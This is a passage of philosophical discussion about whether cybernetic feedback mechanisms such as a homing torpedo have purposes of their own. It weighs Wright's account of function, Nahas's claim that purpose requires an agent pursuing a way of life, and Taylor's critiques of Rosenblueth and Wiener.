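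Wright's formula does not clearly exclude the torpedo. The rudder moves because it receives a current from the microphones, and this explanation does not involve hitting ships. But the engineers connected the microphones to the rudder that way because, as they knew, the arrangement brings torpedoes to ships. If this second explanation counts under Wright's formula, the torpedo turns for the sake of reaching the ship. However, it does so only because of what the engineers knew and wanted, so the question of whose purpose it is arises again.

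### Does purpose need an agent?

Nahas gives the most recent full assessment of the exchange. He places Taylor among the critics and argues that the cybernetic account lacks an *agent*, something that has the goals and benefits from achieving them. His main argument concerns extrinsic purposes, which a thing has only in relation to something else. A knife, for example, has a purpose only because somebody uses it to cut. If every purpose were extrinsic, each would depend on another and none could arise. Some things must therefore have purposes of their own, and a theory modeled on artifacts can't explain how they do.

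The reasoning about borrowing is sound, but Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept it. They never said all purpose is extrinsic, and Nahas concedes the idea is only implied. They said the torpedo's purpose is its own, because having a purpose just means steering by error. To answer them, Nahas needs a reason to deny this that doesn't assume a torpedo is a mere tool.

He finds one in our everyday practice of explaining what people and animals do by their purposes. Nahas thinks a scientific account of purpose has to make sense of this practice. It may change the concept somewhat, but if it changes the concept too much, it replaces it instead of explaining it. Taylor applied much the same standard in 1950, when he compared the feedback definition to using a plus sign for multiplication.

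Rosenblueth and Wiener were less concerned with everyday usage. As Nahas acknowledges, they wanted a concept that scientists could use, and they held that a method of study did not commit them to a view about what things really are. That would be a good defense if cyberneticians had kept to it. At the seventh of the Macy conferences, where many of them met, the physiologist Ralph Gerard complained that the group had begun by saying that things behaved "as if" they were alike and had then slipped into saying that they were. The French philosopher Raymond Ruyer wrote in 1961 that everyone knows feedback imitates purpose, but that we need to know whether the imitation is "an isomorphism or a caricature".

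Nahas proposes that an agent is a system that pursues a particular way of life. A fox's hunting, denning and raising of cubs fit together as parts of such a life. A torpedo's turns do not belong to any life, and its function depends on the lives of the people who use it. Nahas thus explains artifacts through organisms, while the cyberneticians tried to do the reverse. But "pursues" already suggests a goal, so his proposal is open to the complaint that critics have made about desire in Taylor's account and "strives" in the 1943 paper. Nahas could answer that some notion of an agent has to come first, and that biologists can observe agents without defining them in other terms. That answer would put him closer to Taylor's 1966 view, that agents bring about their actions and nothing more basic explains this, than to Taylor's earlier reply to Rosenblueth and Wiener.
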